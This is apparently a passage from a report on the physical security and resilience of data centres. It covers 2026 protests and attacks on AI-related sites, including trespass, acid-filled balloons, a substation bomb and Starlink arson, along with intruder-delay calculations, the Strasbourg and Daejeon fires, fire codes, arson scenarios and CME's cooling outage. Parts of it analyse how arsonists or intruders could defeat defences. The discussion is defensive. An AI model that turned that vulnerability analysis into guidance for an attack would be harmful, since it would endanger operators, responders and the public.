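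In 2026 the group turned to a building site in Amsterdam's Sloterdijk district, where the British company Pure Data Centres is building three 85-metre towers for Microsoft. Activists occupied the site in July and briefly stopped work, according to ServerNews' *Более сотни протестующих проникли на стройплощадку ЦОД Microsoft в Амстердаме*. Africanews' *Netherlands* (2026) reports that about 100 people, or several hundred according to the organisers, got in on 6 November using ladders and a hole they had cut in the fence. Some climbed a crane.

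Police detained between 150 and 200 people on suspicion of trespassing, according to NDTV's *Protesters Climb Crane, Set Off Flares At Microsoft Data Centre Site* (2026). Only 100 reportedly got in, so either that count was low or police also detained people outside. One officer was slightly hurt, and protesters accused the police of using force and tear gas. HotNews.ro's *Activiștii au invadat șantierul unui centru de date Microsoft din Amsterdam* (2026) adds that members of a Europe-wide campaign, Stop Dirty Data Centres, also demonstrated at the site that day but stayed outside the fence.

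Geef Tegengas objected to Microsoft's work for the Israeli army and for ICE, the US immigration agency. In a statement carried by Blik op Nieuws' *Honderden activisten bezetten bouwplaats datacenter Amsterdam*, it also said that the site would take up space during a housing shortage and use as much electricity as all of Amsterdam's households. No one has independently confirmed the electricity claim, and it looks too high. The site can draw at most 78 megawatts, or about 683 gigawatt-hours over a full year. Divided among Amsterdam's nearly half a million households, that is about 1,400 kilowatt-hours each, while the average Dutch household uses roughly 2,500. The data centre could still use as much electricity as half the city's homes, so the concern is fair.

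Protesters also accuse the developer of splitting one large project into three to avoid Dutch limits on big data centres. ServerNews reports that the project had approval before either the national restrictions or Amsterdam's 2019 moratorium took effect, and that its area is below the national threshold. If those dates are right, the developer had no need to split the project to avoid the limits.

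### Damage, threats and violence

In July 2026 (June, according to ServerNews), Extinction Rebellion went further than trespass at the same Amsterdam site. Activists from the international climate movement, which describes its methods as non-violent, threw balloons filled with paint and a corrosive liquid at the foundations, hoping to weaken the concrete and steel. CNews' *Стройплощадку дата-центра Microsoft закидали «бомбочками» с кислотой, чтобы ускорить коррозию арматуры*, which relays a report by The Register, calls the method's effectiveness doubtful. Pure Data Centres said that construction was unaffected and that it would take legal action.

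The activists said that data centres worsen the climate crisis and that AI helps Israel in its treatment of the Palestinians. They accepted that AI has some useful applications but thought most were undesirable, because people lose their jobs to AI and developers take artists' work to build it. They told the Dutch newspaper NRC that they planned similar actions at other sites. The action was an attempt to damage a building, though nobody was reported hurt. Damage to foundations may only show up later, so a developer has to inspect the concrete even if work never stopped.

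A more dangerous attack took place in Mesa, Arizona, on 21 June 2026. Prosecutors accuse a 23-year-old man of breaking into an electricity substation that supplies data centres and causing an explosion and fire while trying to install a homemade bomb. He called the emergency services after suffering severe burns. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Man accused of causing explosion at Mesa SRP substation* puts the damage at $148,000. KJZZ's *AZ man faces 5 felony charges* (2026) reports that he is in custody on a $1 million bond and that his trial is set for March 2027.

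Neither outlet gives a motive or reports that a data centre lost power. An anti-AI motive is plausible given the substation's customers, but so far it is a guess. The American Security Project may have been counting the Mesa explosion when it stated that protesters and anti-AI groups have used homemade explosives against data-centre equipment. If so, the think tank has assumed a motive that prosecutors have not yet shown.

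Other attackers have targeted people instead of buildings. In April 2026 someone fired 13 shots at the front door of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Days later a man threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters carrying kerosene, a lighter and an anti-AI manifesto. KPBS's *El Centro resident arrested for allegedly making online threats* (2026) describes both attacks alongside the arrest of a 22-year-old Californian accused of threatening a data-centre developer on Facebook. At a public meeting about the planned data centre in Imperial, the city manager had asked residents to talk anyone considering violence out of it.

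Guarding data centres would not have protected the councillor, whose front door was the target. Companies and local governments may also need to protect executives, developers and officials at home.

### The arson at a Starlink station in Poland

On the evening of 23 September 2026, two masked people broke through the fence of a ground station near Warsaw that serves Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network. They set fire to equipment and left after about three minutes. Putting the fire out took more than six hours, according to Interia's *Gang łączony z sabotażem w Polsce. Tureckie służby przeprowadziły wielką obławę*, which cites Poland's internal security agency.

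The station is a similar target to a data centre because it is a fixed site, full of electronics, that needs constant power. The fire was a common-cause failure, because it damaged both the electrical system and the backup generator. Bianet's *Dozens detained in raids across Turkey* reports that the station was nevertheless working normally the next day.

Poland blames Russian intelligence for the Starlink sabotage. Associated Press' *Poland Blames Starlink Sabotage on Russia* (2026) reports the arrest in Germany of two Turkish citizens, whom Polish prosecutors accuse of working for a foreign intelligence service. Turkish police later detained 85 people in raids on a criminal gang with alleged links to the case. Russia has an obvious motive because Ukraine's army relies on Starlink. However, Russia has repeatedly denied carrying out sabotage in Europe, and no court has yet tested the evidence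 against the suspects.

If Poland is right that the arsonists were state proxies, their own opinions about technology hardly matter. An owner who watches only for local opponents could miss such attackers, who may have no connection with the site and no public history of opposing it.

### What official assessments can establish

American and European agencies agree that small attacks are a serious danger, but they say little about data centres. In its threat assessment for 2025, the US Department of Homeland Security expected lone offenders and small groups to remain a leading danger because they can attack with little warning, and it expected critical infrastructure to remain a target. Europol, the EU's police agency, counted 58 terrorist attacks in the EU in 2024, of which 34 were completed and the rest failed or were foiled. It attributed 21 of the 58 to left-wing or anarchist groups.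 But Europol sorts attacks by ideology, so its totals don't show how many were aimed at computing. Both assessments predate the shootings, arson and occupations of 2026.

The Associated Press has tracked more than 210 incidents across Europe since February 2022 that Western officials link to Russia, including the burning of a London warehouse that held Starlink equipment for Ukraine, according to UNN's *Poland accused Russia of setting fire to a Starlink station*. Tomasz Siemoniak, the Polish minister responsible for the intelligence services, says that Russia increasingly recruits criminals for such work and that sabotage happens almost daily. The AP's tally covers "malicious activity" as well as sabotage, so it doesn't measure how often buildings are burned down.

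None of the accounts of Middenmeer, Amsterdam or Mesa reports that a working data centre lost service. So very few completed attacks on data centres by individuals and small groups are on record, though there may have been others that operators did not disclose.

A thin record can still put a rough limit on the risk. Suppose there are 10,000 data centres in the world and that, in the six years from 2021 to 2026, no individual or small group destroyed a data hall in any of them. That makes 60,000 site-years without a success. A standard rule in statistics puts the upper limit on the yearly risk, at 95 percent confidence, at three divided by the number of site-years:

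3 / 60,000 = 0.005 percent.

This is an average over thousands of little-known sites. A famous AI campus might face a hundred times the average risk, which would raise the upper limit on its risk to 0.5 percent a year, the same as the risk of attack assumed earlier for the Gulf. The calculation also assumes that the next six years will be like the past six, which is probably too optimistic given how hostility to AI rose in 2026.

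### Why delay must exceed response time

A fence can't stop a determined intruder for long, but it can delay one until someone arrives. Security engineers therefore compare how long the remaining barriers will hold the intruder after an alarm with how long guards or police need to check the alarm and reach the intruder. The protection works only if the delay is longer than the response.

Suppose an intruder needs nine minutes to reach the equipment and guards need six minutes to respond.

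| Stage | Time needed | Time left before the intruder reaches the equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Getting through the fence | 1 minute | 8 minutes |
| Crossing the yard | 1 minute | 7 minutes |
| Opening the outer door | 3 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Opening the inner door | 4 minutes | None |

The guards arrive with two minutes to spare if an alarm sounds as soon as the intruder is through the fence, but two minutes too late if the only alarm is on the outer door and sounds when it opens. With only the door alarm, a fence that took ten minutes to get through would make no difference, because nobody would know the intruder was there. An inner door that held for seven minutes instead of four would let the guards arrive with a minute to spare.

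Extra sensors help only if they detect intruders while there is still time to stop them. Suppose one sensor on the fence and another in the yard each detect 80 percent of intruders, independently of each other. Together they detect 1 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 96 percent. An equally good third sensor on the outer door would raise the total to 99.2 percent, but the extra 3.2 percent would be detected too late to stop. If one power fault can disable both early sensors, they don't fail independently, and 96 percent is an overestimate.

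The arsonists at the Polish station left within three minutes. Police can rarely reach a rural site that quickly, so a faster alarm would probably have changed little unless a stronger barrier also protected the equipment. An owner who can't delay intruders until police arrive has to rely on limiting the damage and recovering fast, as evidently happened at the station.

The Amsterdam occupation showed another limit, since the police said they had tried and failed to prevent it. Response time runs until enough people have arrived to stop the intruders, and two guards who arrive promptly can't remove a hundred protesters. Guards also shouldn't respond to a sit-in as they would to an armed attack.

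### Distance, vehicle barriers, cameras and police

Distance from the road gives guards more time and weakens any blast, because the pressure falls quickly as it spreads. Under the usual scaling rule, a charge must be eight times as large to put the same peak pressure on a wall twice as far away. Where land is cheap, space is therefore often better protection than thicker concrete. A city like Amsterdam, where developers build data centres as towers, may have little space to spare.

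Distance protects a building only if vehicles can't cross it, so owners put bollards, heavy planters, ditches or banks of earth along the boundary. International standards rate barriers by the weight and speed of the vehicle they can stop. Speed matters more than weight because a vehicle's energy rises with the square of its speed. A 7.5-tonne lorry carries about 1.9 megajoules at 80 kilometres an hour and a quarter of that at 40. A bend in the approach road slows vehicles, which can make an ordinary barrier much more effective. Lorries with fuel and equipment still have to get in, and staff can check them at a gate well away from the buildings. Controlling insiders and access within the building takes different measures.

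Cameras can detect an intruder only if software or a person notices the intruder on screen in time. False alarms make this harder. A site with five false alarms a day and one real intrusion a year would have more than 1,800 false alarms for each real one. Guards who know this will tend to respond more slowly. A camera that lets them check an alarm from their desks can save more time than another sensor.

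Cameras can help to solve an attack even if they don't prevent it. Polish prosecutors said footage from the Starlink station pointed to arson, according to Babel's *Fire at “Starlink” station in Poland was arson*. German police arrested the two main suspects 19 days after the fire.

Cameras and alert staff may also detect preparations for an attack. Polish authorities detained another person, whom they accuse of scouting the station and its security. Someone photographing a fence may be a journalist, a campaigner or a neighbour, so staff need a way to report what they see without treating every visitor as a suspect.

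The police can respond faster if they already know the site's entrances, hazards and contacts, and have agreed with its guards on who will do what. They can also act on warnings that never reach the owner. Amazon's guards could not have been expected to read a militia forum, but a member of the public who did warned the FBI, which then had three months to investigate. Residents who oppose a data centre may be the first to hear a neighbour talk about burning it down. They are more likely to report it if the company and the police have treated residents' objections as legitimate.

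## The data centre fires in Strasbourg and Daejeon

In the early hours of 10 March 2021, a fire destroyed a data centre building in Strasbourg owned by the French hosting company OVHcloud (OVH). On 26 September 2025, another fire stopped all 709 computer systems at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon. There is no evidence that anyone started either fire deliberately. French investigators traced the first to backup power equipment but did not establish its exact cause. *Police raid NIRS offices over South Korea data centre fire* (Lee, 2025) reports that the police inquiry in Daejeon centred on professional negligence. The state auditor later blamed unlicensed contractors. Neither site existed mainly to run AI, but both fires help to show what an arsonist could destroy and which defences would limit the damage.

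### How the Strasbourg fire spread

The fullest account of the Strasbourg fire is BEA-RI's *Rapport d'enquête sur l'incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022), from the French state's bureau for investigating industrial accidents. The building, SBG2, had six levels on a steel frame and wooden floors with a fire-resistant coating. Openings in its walls saved electricity by letting in outside air to cool the servers.

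At 12.35 am a UPS on the ground floor and its batteries caught fire almost simultaneously, although they were in separate rooms. The batteries were lead-acid, an older type that BEA-RI considers more stable than lithium. Technicians had worked on the same UPS that morning, and a sensor beside it recorded unusual humidity at 11.15 pm and again just before the fire. Techzine's *OVH opens fire-fortified datacenter at the site of its 2021 fire* reports that water seeping onto an inverter, part of the UPS, started the fire. The official finding is less definite. BEA-RI thought that liquid could have caused a short circuit but could not rule out a sensor error or a fault in the maintenance work, and OVH told it that no operating data from the UPS existed.

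| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12.35 am | The fire alarm sounds |
| 12.42 am | The guard calls the fire service |
| 12.59 am | Firefighters arrive and see electrical arcs |
| 1.13–1.28 am | OVH shuts off the site's backup power |
| 1.28 am | Fire has spread across the whole floor above |
| 1.50 am | The grid company cuts the supply |
| 2.00 am | The whole building is alight |
| About 2.30 am | BEA-RI considers the site electrically safe |
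| 2.57 am | A fireboat arrives |
| 10.02 am | The fire is out |

The fire destroyed SBG2 and four of the 12 rooms in the neighbouring SBG1, but nobody was hurt. At the worst point, about 3.6 million websites were offline. BEA-RI gives no figure for lost data. DCD's *OVHcloud is the damp inverter the smoking gun* reports customers' claims that OVH had wrongly led them to believe it was backing up their data.

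### How Daejeon lost its data

The Daejeon fire began during work to make the site safer. 국가인공지능전략위원회's *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a report by South Korea's national AI strategy committee, explains that the data centre opened in 2005 with a separate battery room in the basement. After 2012 its operator, the National Information Resources Service, began putting batteries in the server rooms, and in 2014 it introduced lithium-ion batteries. The agency became aware of the danger after a battery fire at a commercial data centre in Pangyo in 2022, and decided to move the batteries back downstairs.

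It hired two companies for the work, but unregistered subcontractors did much of it. According to Financial News' *BAI* (2026), the state auditor found that they had not fully cut the power to the battery racks or properly insulated the cable ends. The auditor presumes that sparks between two racks started the fire. Uptime Institute's *South Korean data center fire sparks a stark reminder* (2025) places the first failure in the basement, but the official account places it on the fifth floor, in the server room that burned out.

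The fire started at about 8.15 pm. Staff cut the power to the burning room at 11.02 pm and finished shutting down the other systems at 6.20 the next morning. Asia Business Daily's *Occurred While Power Was Being Cut Off for Battery Replacement* reports that firefighters had the fire under control after about ten hours. They put it out completely at 6 pm, almost 22 hours after it began. One worker suffered burns to the face and arms.

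The fire directly damaged only 96 of the 709 systems that went down. Engineers restored cooling on the lower floors within two days. Another fifth-floor server room had not burned, but crews could not restore its power until 11 October because they first had to clean dust off the equipment. Soot on undamaged racks could delay an AI data centre's recovery in the same way.

By 14 November the agency had restored 693 systems in Daejeon. It moved the remaining 16 to a site in Daegu and finished on 30 December, 95 days after the fire. The auditor found that the agency had concentrated on the worst-damaged rooms instead of the most important systems. Twelve of the 58 highest-priority systems took more than three weeks to restore.

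According to TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way*, 95 of the 96 damaged systems had backups. The exception, G-Drive, lost all 858 terabytes of the work files that about 125,000 officials kept there. In Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost*, an official says nobody backed up G-Drive because it was "large-capacity, low-performance storage".

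The amount of data was not much of an obstacle. A link carrying 100 gigabits a second could have copied all of it to another city in 19 hours:

858 × 10¹² bytes × 8 / 10¹¹ bits per second ≈ 69,000 seconds.

AI developers also keep large files on cheap storage. One common training method stores about 14 bytes per parameter, so a checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model takes up 14 terabytes. The 858 terabytes lost in Daejeon would hold about 61 such checkpoints. An operator that classed old checkpoints as bulk data could leave them without a backup, as happened in Daejeon.

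Even systems with backups were often slow to recover, because many had no standby servers and staff had to restore the copies by hand and wait for new equipment. South Korea has since budgeted 212 billion won to run 13 systems at two sites at once, and 94 billion won to keep replicated data for another 121. That is about 16 billion won per system for near-continuous service, compared with 0.8 billion for a copy that can take days to bring into use. For AI training, the cheaper option may be enough if the operator can find replacement chips.

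The agency first estimated the damage at 59.7 billion won. The auditor's estimate was higher, at 351.1 billion won (about $260 million), because it included social costs, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026).

### Early detection and fire walls

Fire protection works in stages, starting with detection, and each stage gains time for the next. In an air-sampling system, a fan draws air through pipes with small holes, and a sensor measures how much light any smoke particles scatter. The system can detect smoke too thin for an ordinary ceiling detector. But air from all the holes mixes before it reaches the sensor, so smoke that enters only one of 20 equal holes is diluted to a twentieth of its original concentration. Strong cooling airflow dilutes it further, and dust can block the holes.

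Fire detection does no damage, although false alarms can slow the response, as they do with cameras. It worked very well at Strasbourg, where the guard reached the burning room within two minutes and everyone got out. The building still burned down because it had no automatic suppression system and nobody could safely fight the fire by hand.

Fire-resistant walls and floors confine heat and smoke to one part of the building. They need no electricity and do no damage. Their rating, such as one or two hours, is how long a sample withstands a standard furnace test. Open doors, unsealed cable holes and ventilation openings all let fire or smoke past an otherwise intact wall. At Strasbourg, smoke reached detectors on every floor within 15 minutes. According to a summary of the local fire service's findings posted on the NANOG mailing list, a forum for network engineers, the building's two inner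 courtyards acted as chimneys.

A fire barrier, like a barrier against intruders, has to hold for longer than the response takes. SBG2's floors had a one-hour fire rating, and by 53 minutes after the alarm the fire had spread across the floor above (another passage in BEA-RI's report says 67 minutes). Firefighters could not use large amounts of water until about 115 minutes after the alarm, when the electrical danger had passed. OVH has since decided to raise the rating to 120 minutes. At Strasbourg that would have left a margin of only about five minutes, so the company also had to shorten the response.

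The neighbouring buildings are better evidence that fire walls work. SBG3 stood behind a two-hour fire wall and suffered less than SBG1, which had no such protection, even though someone had left fire doors open during the evacuation. OVH (2022) told BEA-RI that it would build no more data centres with SBG2's cooling design and was fitting its ventilation openings with fire-resistant shutters that close when a detector senses fire.

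### Putting out the fire with gas or water

A clean agent is a gas that puts out flames and leaves little or no residue. Some agents absorb heat from the flame. Others, such as nitrogen and argon, lower the oxygen level until most materials stop burning. If x cubic metres of inert gas enter for every cubic metre of room, and mixed air escapes through a vent, the oxygen level falls from 20.9 percent to

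20.9 × e^(−x) percent.

Reaching 12.5 percent takes x = ln(20.9 / 12.5) ≈ 0.51, so a 1,000-cubic-metre room needs about 510 cubic metres of gas.

Gas usually does the least damage because it leaves the equipment dry. But in 2016 the noise from a gas test damaged hard drives at ING Bank's data centre in Bucharest and disrupted card payments for hours. Fluorine-based agents can also produce corrosive hydrogen fluoride in a large fire. The gas only works while it stays in the room, and an open door or running ventilation can let it out. If the source is still hot when fresh air returns, the fire can start again.

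Sprinklers can keep cooling a fire for as long as they have water. A pre-action system reduces the risk of a leak by keeping water out of the pipes until a detector senses fire. Each sprinkler then stays closed until heat breaks its glass bulb. If someone knocks a sprinkler off by accident, no water comes out unless a detector has also sensed fire. But a failed detector or a closed valve can keep water out of the pipes during a real fire.

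A sprinkler releases roughly 100 litres a minute, so in 20 minutes it drops about two tonnes of water on the equipment below, which may ruin several racks of chips. But a firefighter's hose can deliver several times as much water, usually later, when the fire is larger. BEA-RI points out that an automatic system can also release water before anyone has cut the power, without exposing a firefighter to electrocution.

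Water mist is a compromise between gas and sprinklers. A litre of water has a surface area of 6 square metres in drops one millimetre across, and 60 square metres in drops a tenth of a millimetre across. The finer drops evaporate faster, so less water absorbs the same heat, and the steam displaces some of the oxygen around the flame. Mist therefore tends to leave less water behind than ordinary sprinklers. But it is less able to reach a fire inside a cabinet, and strong airflow can carry it away.

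### Cutting the power and getting firefighters in

Cutting the power to a data centre is hard because it is designed to stay on. At Strasbourg, OVH had to stop the generators from starting automatically. The grid company had to cut the supply from a substation elsewhere because the fire was too close to the switching equipment on the site. The batteries then kept some circuits live for about 20 minutes. The fire service's log records electricity on the site until 3.28 am, an hour later than BEA-RI's estimate of when the site was safe.

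Cutting the power during a fire interrupts service, often in rooms that are not burning. In Pangyo the batteries were in the basement, away from the servers. According to *Failure Event*, from the American electricity research institute EPRI, the fire service cut power to the whole building, which interrupted the messaging, transport and finance services of the internet company Kakao. OVH is installing remote switches that can cut power to one zone at a time. With similar switches, an AI data centre might lose one hall and keep serving users from the next, but any training run that needed both halls would still stop.

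Firefighters also need water, plans of the building and permission to enter. BEA-RI found that the crews at Strasbourg had one hydrant, which supplied less than 60 cubic metres an hour. OVH says there were two, about 150 metres apart. BEA-RI doubts that a supply meeting the legal minimum would have saved SBG2, because the crews could not have used it soon enough. A fireboat with two water cannon, each delivering 4,500 litres a minute, helped save the neighbouring buildings. OVH has since added a 120-cubic-metre tank and arranged for fire services to visit all its sites within four months of the fire.

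In Daejeon, security rules hindered fire safety. Five months before the fire, an official at the data centre refused a fire inspection on the grounds that the server rooms were a security zone. During the fire, staff asked firefighters not to use water on the equipment, and crews struggled to get the building's plans, according to Asia Business Daily's report on a parliamentary hearing.

Operators of AI data centres have good reasons to keep strangers away from model weights, so they could easily repeat this. They can vet local firefighters in advance, escort them on visits and keep current plans in a secure place that the crew can open. They should also agree beforehand that the fire commander decides when to use water, because a manager watching valuable equipment burn is badly placed to weigh water damage against the loss of the whole room.

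### Why lithium batteries keep burning

In thermal runaway, a battery cell heats itself faster than it can lose heat. Overcharging, an internal short circuit or damage can start the process. As the cell gets hotter, its chemicals break down and release more heat, and the separator between its electrodes melts, causing a larger short circuit. Some types of cell also release oxygen. The heat can then set off neighbouring cells.

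Suppose a cell produces 1 watt of heat at 80°C, and its output doubles with every 10 degrees above that. The room is at 25°C, and the cell loses 0.1 watts for each degree it is above room temperature.

| Cell temperature | Heat produced | Heat lost |
|---|---|---|
| 80°C | 1 W | 5.5 W |
| 100°C | 4 W | 7.5 W |
| 110°C | 8 W | 8.5 W |
| 120°C | 16 W | 9.5 W |

These numbers are invented, and real cells vary a lot. Up to about 110°C, the cell in the example will cool down if the original source of heat is removed. By 120°C it produces heat faster than it loses it, and only outside cooling can prevent runaway.

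Asia Business Daily's *Financial Services Restored* reports that the gas system at Daejeon discharged but was ineffective because lithium batteries produce their own oxygen. The heat left in the cells is probably a bigger problem than the oxygen. Gas can put out the flames around a battery without removing enough of that heat, which can keep the reactions going even when there is no flame.

Water removes far more heat than nitrogen. A kilogram of water absorbs about 2.6 megajoules as it warms from 15°C and boils away, while a kilogram of nitrogen absorbs about 0.1 megajoules as it warms by 100 degrees. BEA-RI, which investigated a fire in a lithium battery container in the Pyrenees, favoured large quantities of water for thermal runaway because water both extinguishes the fire and cools the batteries (*Rapport d'Enquête Sur l'incendie d'un container de stockage de batteries*, 2021). It still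 saw a use for inert gas against fires that start outside the batteries. Water has trouble reaching cells inside a sealed pack, however. Asia Business Daily reports that firefighters in Daejeon kept the burnt packs in tanks of water for two to three days in case they caught fire again.

Putting out the flames can also create an explosion risk if the cells keep releasing flammable gas. The Uptime Institute warns that failing cells give off hydrogen, carbon monoxide and hydrogen fluoride, which can build up quickly in confined underground rooms. The basement chosen for the batteries in Daejeon therefore needed ventilation and gas detection as well as fire walls.

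Separate battery rooms keep heat, smoke and firefighting water away from the servers. Daejeon's server room would have been much safer if the batteries had been kept elsewhere. But separation protects equipment and data better than it protects service, as the Pangyo fire showed. Monitoring also has limits. The official investigation found no warning signs from before the Pangyo fire, even though the batteries had a management system, according to Cha, in *[Q&A] Lee Jong-ho*.

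Not every battery fire in a data centre becomes a disaster. On 2 October 2025 a fire broke out in a UPS at another data centre in Daejeon, and officials suspected that one of its batteries was the cause. Firefighters put it out in 39 minutes, according to The Korea Daily's *Fire breaks out at Lotte Innovate Data Center in Daejeon*. The article doesn't explain why this fire was so much easier to stop, so the incident is weak evidence for any particular defence.

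### What the fire codes require

The US National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) writes model standards that become binding when a government adopts them. Insurers and customers may also require them by contract.

NFPA 75 covers rooms that contain computer equipment. It calls for a fire risk assessment, automatic detection, a way to disconnect the equipment's power, and walls with at least one hour's fire resistance. If the building has sprinklers, the computer room must normally have them too, so a clean agent (a fire-suppressing gas) usually supplements them. If the building has no sprinklers, the owner can generally choose sprinklers, a clean agent or both for the room.

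NFPA 2001 sets rules for clean-agent systems. The gas must normally stay at 85 percent or more of its design concentration for ten minutes, up to the height of the equipment, or long enough for trained people to respond. If fresh air mixes evenly into a 1,000-cubic-metre room, the leak can be no more than about

1,000 × ln(1 / 0.85) / 10 ≈ 16 cubic metres a minute.

A one-square-metre gap lets through 18 cubic metres of air a minute even when the air moves at only 0.3 metres a second, so installers test how airtight the room is. The standard also excludes chemicals that can burn without air.

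NFPA 855 covers stationary batteries above certain sizes. Its 2023 general rules for indoor lithium-ion systems require a two-hour fire separation from the rest of the building. They limit battery groups to 50 kilowatt-hours, with gaps of about 0.9 metres, and each fire compartment to 600 kilowatt-hours. The local authority can allow more if fire tests support it. One test, UL 9540A, measures whether a failure spreads from cell to cell and which gases it releases. Under the 600-kilowatt-hour limit, the 8.3 megawatt-hours of UPS batteries in the earlier example of a 100-megawatt site would need 14 compartments.

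European rules are more scattered. EN 50600-2-5 covers physical security in data centres, including protection against fires that start inside. Other standards cover air-sampling detectors (EN 54-20), gas systems (EN 15004), sprinklers (EN 12845) and water mist (EN 14972). The standards are largely voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. National building rules set the legal minimum.

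At Strasbourg, French rules required self-closing fire doors and walls that could resist fire for two hours around battery-charging rooms above a certain size, but did not explicitly cover the UPS room next door, where the other fire began. BEA-RI recommended extending the rules to any room with equipment that charges the batteries. It also recommended covering lithium batteries, because the existing rules were written for types that give off hydrogen while charging. It thought SBG2's battery rooms should have met the existing fire-resistance rules. OVH replied that they did, with two-hour walls and a one-hour door.

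No French rule required automatic fire suppression at the site. BEA-RI did not ask for data centres as a whole to come under the law on environmentally hazardous sites, because the fire had hurt nobody and had caused limited environmental harm. That is a sensible basis for public safety rules, but a building can comply with them and still lose everything inside to a fire. An AI company that wants to protect its chips has to set a higher standard itself.

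South Korea found a similar weakness in its public sector. It had tightened the rules for private data centres after Pangyo, but in June 2025 nearly 70 percent of the public facilities running the country's most important systems still had no separate battery room. A standard in force since 11 February 2026 requires operators to leave gaps between batteries, separate them from computers and UPS equipment with fire walls, and track their service life. It also bans power cables from running through battery rooms.

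### Whether the same designs withstand arson

Fire protection usually assumes that only one fire starts at a time, which is reasonable for accidents. If a site has one serious fire every 50 years and each takes two hours to control, the chance that a second, unrelated fire starts during the first is 2 / (50 × 8,760), or about 1 in 220,000. That figure doesn't apply to arson, because an arsonist can start more than one fire. An accident can also start more than one fire when equipment shares a cable. At Strasbourg, a stronger battery room alone would have contained only one of the two fires.

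The assumption matters for water supplies. Under NFPA 855, a sprinkler system for indoor lithium batteries typically has to deliver 12.2 litres a minute per square metre over an area of 232 square metres, or about 2,830 litres a minute. At that rate, a tank as large as the one OVH added for firefighters would last 42 minutes with one fire and 21 with two. Firefighters and gas are also limited. Once a gas system has discharged its supply, the room has no gas protection until someone connects a reserve.

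Fire walls don't run out the way gas does. If every compartment holds, two fires destroy two compartments and the rest of the building survives. An owner who takes arson seriously should therefore probably spend on more compartments with longer fire ratings before buying more gas. BEA-RI already recommends fire walls and floors between rooms that back each other up. In a building with ten compartments, two accidental fires in different compartments would have only a 1 in 45 chance of hitting a particular pair. But an arsonist who knows which rooms matter can target them, so the owner still needs off-site copies.

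An arsonist may also start a fire where designers thought one unlikely. Designers use accident records to decide what to protect, so they concentrate on batteries, power equipment and cables, and may give much less protection to corridors, loading areas and the outside of the building. SBG1 caught fire from outside, which suggests that owners should use non-combustible outer walls, leave clear space between buildings, and put fire walls between generators and the halls they supply. Owners can also extend detection and sprinklers to the whole building and fit valves that raise an alarm when anyone closes them.

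Arson can lengthen the response too. Police may hold firefighters back until they are sure that no attacker or explosive device remains. At Strasbourg, water was in full use 115 minutes after the alarm. A 30-minute wait would have made that 145 minutes, longer than even the two hours that OVH's new walls are designed to resist fire. Automatic sprinklers are more valuable against arson than against accidents, because they can work while firefighters wait outside. Planning with police in advance, which also helps against intruders, can shorten the wait if it settles who decides when firefighters may enter.

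## The cooling failure that stopped CME's trading, 2025

On the evening of 27 November 2025, CME Group, which runs one of the world's largest futures and options exchanges, halted trading because a data centre near Chicago was overheating. Its futures and options markets stayed shut for nearly eleven hours. There was no fire, and the site never lost power. The site's owner, CyrusOne, blamed staff and contractors who had not followed the procedure for protecting the cooling towers from frost. The building was not an AI data centre, but AI racks produce much more heat in the same space, and their chips can overheat within seconds if the coolant stops flowing.

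### From frost precautions to a trading halt

CME sold the data centre in Aurora, Illinois, to CyrusOne in 2016 and leased back space for its trading computers. The site's cooling towers release heat by letting some water evaporate, and in freezing weather the rest can turn to ice. According to Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025), staff did not follow the procedure for draining the towers, which overloaded the cooling system. Carrier Management (2025), which draws on a confidential report into the cause, adds that staff and contractors had switched the towers to a cold-weather mode the day before the halt.

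Bloomberg Law's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025) gives the time of the first warning to clients. *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb*, by Doherty, Almeida and colleagues (2025), gives the time of the halt, and The TRADE's *CME Group markets remain halted* (2025) gives the reopening time.

| Central time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 November | Staff and contractors switch the towers to cold-weather mode |
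| 27 November, 4.19 am | CyrusOne first warns clients of a problem |
| 27 November, 8.41 pm | CME tells clients that its markets have halted |
| 28 November, 7.30 am | Futures and options trading resumes |
| 28 November, end of the trading day | All CME's trading operations are working again |

Bloomberg Law reported that the first problems occurred about 12 hours before the outage, but more than 16 hours passed between the warning and the halt. Bloomberg Law probably counted only to the start of the evening trading session at 5 pm.

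CME says the first attempts to repair the fault made it worse and eventually caused several chillers to fail. CyrusOne's earliest statement, quoted in TechRepublic's *Global Futures Reopen After CME Suffers Data Center Cooling Failure*, mentioned only the chillers and so left out the original problem. The temperature inside passed 38°C (100°F) despite the cold outside. Engineers restarted some chillers at limited capacity and brought in temporary cooling equipment.

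The halt affected trading in gold, oil and interest-rate contracts, among other products. It also affected firms with their own servers in the building, and some banks had to turn clients away, according to *Chicago data centre outage forced clearers to turn away clients*.

### Why the spare cooling did not help

The headline *'N+2' data centre cooling outage causes chaos in futures market* (de Wet, 2025) describes the site's cooling as N+2, meaning it had two spare units. CyrusOne also advertised "free cooling" there, which uses cold weather to do some of the chillers' work when it is below about -1°C outside.

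Extra chillers help when one breaks down, but a chiller only moves heat from the building's water to another water circuit, and at Aurora the towers had to release that heat outdoors. If the towers can't keep up, every chiller that depends on them is affected. Mishandling the towers was therefore a common-cause failure, and a third spare chiller connected to the same towers would probably have made little difference. Data Center Frontier's *2025 Data Center Failures* lists other things that redundant chillers may share, including controls, pipes, power supplies and operating procedures.

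Industry executives told Bloomberg that the roughly twenty-year-old site lacked automatic controls that could have corrected the mistake. The mistake was a common one. Uptime Institute's *Uptime Announces Annual Outage Analysis Report 2026* (2026) lists failure to follow established procedures as still the leading cause of outages that involve human error.

### Why CME did not switch to its second site

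CME had a backup data centre in the New York area and a plan for moving there. It stayed in Aurora because its information suggested the outage would be short. Carrier Management says the move would have been complex and trading could not have continued seamlessly during it.

CME had some reason to wait. Moving to New York would also have interrupted trading, and many of its customers' servers were in the same hot building. Some of the largest traders might therefore have been missing when trading resumed, which would have made prices less reliable. But each new promise of a quick repair also made it easy to keep waiting.

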